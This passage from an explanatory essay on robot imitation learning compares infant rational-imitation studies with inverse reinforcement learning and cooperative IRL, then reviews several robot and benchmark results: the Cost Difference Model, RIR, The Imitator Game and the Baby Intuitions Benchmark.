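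In simulations of small grid worlds, a robot had to learn from demonstrated routes how bad it was to cross lava. The median loss from getting the human's options wrong was zero, because the robot's beliefs usually didn't shift enough to change what it did. But some errors caused large losses. The worst came when the human's actual options and the robot's model of them each included routes that the other lacked, and the best route was only in the robot's model. In extreme cases, the robot took the human's choice as strong evidence for the opposite of what she wanted.

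If the human does something the robot's model ruled out, the robot can at least detect that its model is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that it then fall back on a safe default. A robot that misses the blanket gets no such warning, because a head touch is also possible with free hands.

The best reply is that a learner can infer constraints as well as goals. Twelve-month-olds seemed to do this when they expected an obstacle behind the screen in the jumping cartoon. In the lamp example, suppose the learner misses the blanket but allows a 10% chance that something it can't see is keeping the adult from using her hands. After three independent head touches, its probability of a hidden benefit is 0.44 instead of 0.98, and its probability of a hidden constraint has risen to 0.61. It would use its hand and have a good reason to look again or ask. This works only if the designer included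 hidden constraints among the possibilities. Nobody can list every reason a person might not do the obvious thing, but a general allowance for unknown obstacles is much better than none.

### Teaching and being watched

Standard IRL assumes that the demonstrator is just doing the task while the learner watches. The adult in the head-touch experiment was demonstrating to the infants, and Király and colleagues found that the difference between the conditions disappeared when she wasn't demonstrating to them. A good lesson can also be an inefficient way to do the task. Someone who makes coffee as fast as possible won't show a robot where the spare coffee is or what to do when the machine jams.

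Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues dealt with this in 2016 by modeling the problem as a two-player game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The human and the robot are both rewarded according to the human's reward function, but only the human knows what it is, so both benefit if the robot learns it quickly. This gives the human a reason to choose instructive actions over efficient ones, and the robot a reason to ask questions and to interpret her actions as partly intended to inform it. They showed that acting as she would alone is not always the human's best strategy.

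Teaching makes each demonstration more informative. Suppose the adult in the lamp example knows whether the benefit is real and picks the right demonstration for the learner 95% of the time. One head touch then multiplies the learner's odds that the benefit is real by 19 instead of 7.4. This raises the probability to 0.68, enough for the learner to touch the lamp with its head. This comes close to Király and colleagues' revised theory, in which infants expect a lesson to contain something worth learning.

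The learner can now also make the error of mistaking an ordinary action for a lesson and reading too much into it. Freedman and colleagues list wrong assumptions about how far a person is teaching among the known sources of error in this kind of learning. Signals such as eye contact or calling the learner's name could help a robot distinguish lessons from ordinary actions, as they may for infants.

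### Whose goal is it?

A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, without starting to want coffee itself. Russell uses this example to distinguish inferring a goal from adopting it. The infant in the head-touch task does both. She works out that the adult wanted to light the lamp, then lights it for her own enjoyment. If robots also adopted the goals they inferred, they would compete with people for things like coffee.

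Cooperative IRL avoids this because the robot's reward depends on whether the human gets what she wants, so the robot is rewarded when she has coffee, not when it has coffee itself. The toddlers in Christian's example are a better model here than the infants with the lamp, because they work out that an adult is reaching for a clothes peg and hand it over.

When a learner does want to achieve the same thing for itself, it matters whom it copies. Breazeal and Scassellati also asked, "Who should the robot learn from?" The title of *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (2023) gives one possible answer, which is to copy those who want similar things. The worked example implicitly assumed this similarity by giving the learner the same costs and possible benefit as the adult. If the hidden benefit were that a cold lamp soothes a headache, a robot could infer it correctly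 and still have no reason to touch the lamp with its own head.

Helping people get what they want is also hard because their behaviour doesn't always show what they would want on reflection. In the interview, Wiblin gives the example of an alcoholic. An IRL system would conclude from his drinking that one of his goals is to drink a lot, and a system built to serve that goal would bring him another bottle. A defender of IRL may well be right that the system should treat his addiction as a flaw in his planning and not as part of his reward function. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that the system can't learn this distinction from his drinking alone, so its designers or the man himself would have to supply some of the answer.

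## Have machines been built that copy in this way, and how well do they do?

The most direct attempt to reproduce the head-touch result in a machine is the Cost Difference Model. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *Rational imitation for robots*, tested it on two small humanoid robots. One robot copied the other's detour only when no obstacle explained it. More recent systems can work out the goal of a tidying task from one to three demonstrations. They are far more capable than the 2017 robots, but their tests are less like the head-touch experiment.

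### Copying a detour only when nothing explains it

Vanderelst and Winfield treat imitation as a low-effort way to find better methods. On this view, a learner should copy a method only if it is better than its own. But the learner can only estimate how much effort someone else's method takes, and the estimate is less reliable if the method is unfamiliar. When a demonstrator's action seems to take needless effort, the estimate may be wrong, and the learner can find out by trying the action. This idea is close to Gergely's "epistemic hunger".

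In the model, the imitator watches the demonstrator travel to a goal. It starts by assuming that only the end point matters, and plans its own route there from the demonstrator's starting position, around the obstacles that the demonstrator faced. It then compares the two routes:

ΔE = |Ê(observed) − Ê(planned)| · S

Ê is the estimated energy needed for a route, which Vanderelst and Winfield approximated by its length. S is salience, or how much the demonstrated action stands out, which they fixed at 1. If ΔE is below a threshold, the goal is enough to explain the route, and the imitator copies nothing else. If ΔE is above the threshold, the imitator adds the halfway point of the observed route as a subgoal, then plans and compares again. It keeps adding points in between until its planned route and the observed route take about the same energy.

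Suppose (with invented numbers) that the direct route is 2 metres long, the demonstrator's detour is 3 metres and the threshold is 0.5. If the floor is clear, the imitator first plans the direct route. ΔE is then 1, which is above the threshold, so the imitator adds the halfway point. The shortest route through that point is 2.8 metres, which lowers ΔE to 0.2, and the imitator copies the detour by going through it. If a table blocks the direct route, the imitator's first plan is already 2.8 metres long. ΔE is 0.2 from the start, so the imitator copies only the goal.

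The salience term is meant to explain a different infant study, in which an adult made a toy mouse hop across a table. Eighteen-month-olds copied the hopping less when the mouse ended up in a toy house. Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that the mouse entering the house stands out so much that infants discount the hopping before it. The robot experiments didn't test the salience term.

In the first experiment, the imitator always started from a different position from the demonstrator and had a clear path to the goal.

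| Condition | Demonstrator's route | Obstacles in the demonstrator's way | What the imitator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct | No | Went straight to the goal |
| 2 | Programmed detour | No | Copied the detour |
| 3 | Detour chosen by its route planner | Yes | Went straight to the goal |
| 4 | Same programmed detour as in condition 2 | Yes | Went straight to the goal |

Conditions 2 and 3 correspond to the hands-free and hands-occupied conditions. Condition 4 is a useful control because the demonstrator's movement was the same as in condition 2 and only the obstacles differed. It also shows a limit of the model, which takes account of the demonstrator's circumstances but not its actual intention. The demonstrator in condition 4 would have taken the detour even without the obstacles, but the imitator ignored the detour because the obstacles justified it. This is reasonable given what the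 imitator could see, but a demonstrator who has both an obstacle and a good reason for taking the detour can't communicate that reason.

In the second experiment, the imitator had the worse method. Its route planner left out part of the arena, so it took an unnecessary detour, while the demonstrator went straight to the goal. The formula uses the absolute difference in cost, so a route triggers copying whether its cost is surprisingly low or surprisingly high. The imitator added points from the demonstrator's path until it had five, including the start and the goal. These points led it through the area its planner had left out, and it then took the shorter route.

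These experiments show that the rule works when the robot already has the information it needs. An overhead tracking system supplied the positions of the robots and the tables, so the imitator was unlikely to overlook an obstacle the way a learner might overlook the blanket. The formula also compares only how much effort the routes take. If a demonstrator always passes a table on the left when the right is equally short, ΔE is zero and the imitator ignores the preference. In the theory, copying is a way to test how much effort a method takes, but the experiments end when the imitator has copied the detour. They don't include a step in which it finds that the detour wasted time and goes back to the direct route.

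The model is less convincing as an account of infants. It explains the low rate of copying in the hands-occupied condition by assuming that infants who imagine their own hands occupied would plan a head touch themselves. Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledge that this may seem unlikely, and reply that a few infants in other studies used their heads without having seen anyone do it, though none of Meltzoff's 24 control infants did.

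### Writing down the intent as a program

The Cost Difference Model can only infer places to pass through on the way to a goal. Many tasks have a more complicated intent, such as putting the utensils in a pot upright and in order of size. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* describes a system (RIR) that represents such an intent as a short computer program. The program takes a description of any scene and returns the goals, their order and any constraints, which a planner then turns into movements.

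In RIR, a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, takes one to three demonstrations and proposes several programs that might explain them. The planner then scores each program by checking that the demonstrations achieved the proposed goal and comparing what the demonstrator did with other ways of achieving it, since a detour suggests a subgoal only if a more direct plan was available. It also gives higher scores for constraints that would rarely be satisfied by chance. For example, keeping a mug upright all the way to a coaster is evidence that spilling matters, because many other movements would have tipped the mug. The vision-language model uses the scores to propose better programs, and after a few rounds the system keeps the best one.

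The researchers first tested RIR on 35 two-dimensional tasks where the learner had to work out a rule for moving coloured shapes. One rule was to put the largest triangle at the top right and all the others at the bottom left. The baseline used a vision-language model that could revise its own answers but got no scores from the planner. The table gives the share of new scenes in which each system's behaviour satisfied the true rule.

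| Type of task | Demonstrations | RIR | Without planner scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| Spatial with conditions, counting or sequences | 3 | 24% | 14% |

Two more demonstrations of the spatial tasks nearly doubled RIR's success rate but barely improved the baseline's, which suggests that the scores help RIR use additional evidence. People who watched the same demonstrations and described the rule in words also made many mistakes, but they did better than RIR's first choice. RIR matched them only when the researchers counted its five best guesses, which favored RIR because each person gave one answer.

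The researchers then tested RIR on a real robot arm with four long sorting and tidying tasks. RIR inferred the right program for three of the four, whether it had one demonstration or three. The versions without planner scores inferred none correctly. In new scenes, RIR's plans succeeded 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. According to the abstract, RIR beat vision-language baselines by 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 with three. Removing only the planner scores cut success after three demonstrations from 57% to 10%, a drop of 47 points. The 28-point gain is presumably smaller because it was measured against a stronger baseline, since the vision-language model did better when the researchers also removed its detailed reconstruction of the scene.

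Four tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but a fall from three correct programs to none is large enough to take seriously. The 57% figure also comes from checking plans in reconstructed scenes. When the physical arm carried out the plans, it failed more often, mostly because it missed or dropped objects. It followed each plan without checking whether the previous step had worked.

A more basic limitation of RIR is that it can't infer a goal that no demonstration achieved. If someone moves a mug towards a coaster but puts it down elsewhere, RIR gives zero probability to the idea that she was trying to put it on the coaster. Toddlers can infer such goals, as when they open a cabinet for an adult whose hands are full. The researchers accepted the limitation because it makes the search much faster.

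The demonstrations also leave out part of the head-touch problem. A person controlled the robot arm through a virtual reality headset, so the demonstrator and the learner had the same body. The demonstrations therefore didn't test whether RIR could detect that a demonstrator used an odd method because of a limitation the robot didn't share.

### Copying people from video

Robots that learn from ordinary videos of people face this difference. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which a robot sees a video of a person doing a task and must then do it in its own scene. The paper cites the head-touch study as one of the inspirations for its idea of goal-directed imitation. The benchmark has four levels, each changing the robot's scene more than the last. If the person in the video makes tea with a tea bag, the robot may have the same objects in the same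 places, the same objects rearranged, loose tea instead of a tea bag, or no tea but some matcha powder to mix.

Zhou and colleagues tested nine robot-control models, trained on up to 45 tasks from a collection of more than 20,000 pairs of human and robot recordings. On tasks from the training set, the best model in simulation, a version of ACT that uses information from the video, succeeded 81% of the time. On new tasks, given only the human video, the best success rate was 13% in simulation and 29% on real robots. The abstract's figure of below 13% for every model applies only to the simulations. The table shows how four of the models did on new tasks with real robots, as judged by humans.

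| Robot's scene | With only the human video | After 10 robot demonstrations per task |
|---|---|---|
| Same objects, same layout | 21% | 42% |
| Same objects, new layout | 21% | 42% |
| Different object of the same kind | 17% | 39% |
| Object with a different use | 22% | 29% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is using a different kind of object for the same purpose. The drop in the right-hand column supports this, though most of it comes from the strongest model, XSkill, which fell from 56% to 29% at the last step. The left-hand column shows no such drop, and neither do the simulations of tasks from the training set, where success was 62% at the first level and 63% at the last. The researchers attribute the simulated result to a limited stock of objects, which meant that a robot could often handle the substitute much as it had handled the original. The real-robot averages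 come from only five tasks, with one substitution per task at each level.

It isn't clear how much of the poor performance comes from failing to identify the person's intent. Four of the nine models couldn't process the video directly, so they got a written description that included the purpose of the task. One of these, π0.5, still succeeded on only about 4% of new tasks with a real robot before it had any demonstrations of them. The researchers' notes describe a jittery arm and grippers that closed too early or not at all. A robot with these problems would fail even if it had correctly identified what the person wanted. The researchers also trained only the parts of the models that produce movements, not the parts that process images and language, so the scores may understate what the same systems could do with full training.

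To check whether the models used the video, Zhou and colleagues replaced it with one of a different task and left the robot's scene unchanged. One model's success on the original task fell from 67% to zero when the new video was unrelated. ACT's success rate fell from 81% to 30%, and it probably still succeeded sometimes because it had learned to associate the scene with the task during training. Success on a familiar task is therefore weak evidence that a robot has inferred anything from the demonstration.

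### Same movement, different circumstances

The head-touch experiment changed the demonstrator's circumstances, but The Imitator Game changes the robot's, so a robot could get a perfect score without detecting that a person's hands were full. The main experiments with RIR also test whether an inferred intent carries over to new scenes. Neither study shows a robot the same movement with and without a circumstance that explains it, as Vanderelst and Winfield did in conditions 2 and 4.

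An older benchmark includes a comparison of this kind, although it tests what a machine predicts and not what it copies. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) bases its tests on infant looking-time studies. A model is shown eight short videos of a simple shape moving to an object, then a test video, and its prediction error stands in for an infant's surprise. In one test, the shape first either goes around a barrier or follows exactly the same path with no barrier there. When the shape later takes an inefficient path, the model's error should be higher if the shape had earlier gone around a barrier than if it had been inefficient all along.

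Gandhi and colleagues tested three neural networks, two trained by behavioural cloning and one trained to predict the next video frame. All three nearly always predicted that an efficient shape would stay efficient, scoring about 99% in a version where both paths took the same time. On the test with the missing barrier, they scored 74%, 57% and 50%, where 50% is chance. The networks had learned from thousands of videos that shapes take short paths, but two of them made little or no use of the evidence that a particular shape didn't.

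In *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, Stojnic, Gandhi and colleagues later compared three similar networks with 11-month-olds who watched the videos at home. The infants looked longer when a previously efficient shape took an inefficient path (p = 0.008). When the shape had been inefficient from the start, their looking times didn't differ significantly (p = 0.12), but the two results also didn't differ significantly from each other (p = 0.48). So the infants didn't clearly distinguish between the two shapes either.

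The networks in this study predicted that the inefficient shape would stay inefficient. This conflicts with the 2021 paper's report that the models wrongly predicted such shapes would become efficient. Stojnic and colleagues count the new result as a difference from infants, who tended to look longer when the shape remained inefficient. But it's sensible to expect a shape that has taken eight needless detours to take another. If the aim is to predict behaviour well, the networks' prediction may be better, even though it is less like an infant's.

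Gandhi and colleagues suggested that Bayesian inverse planning might do better than their networks, but warned that it would be hard to adapt to the benchmark. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) takes this approach, and describes the efficiency test as requiring a model to expect efficient action "unless evidence suggests otherwise". A Bayesian model can easily express this by treating efficiency as a prior belief about agents in general, which a particular agent's behaviour can overturn.
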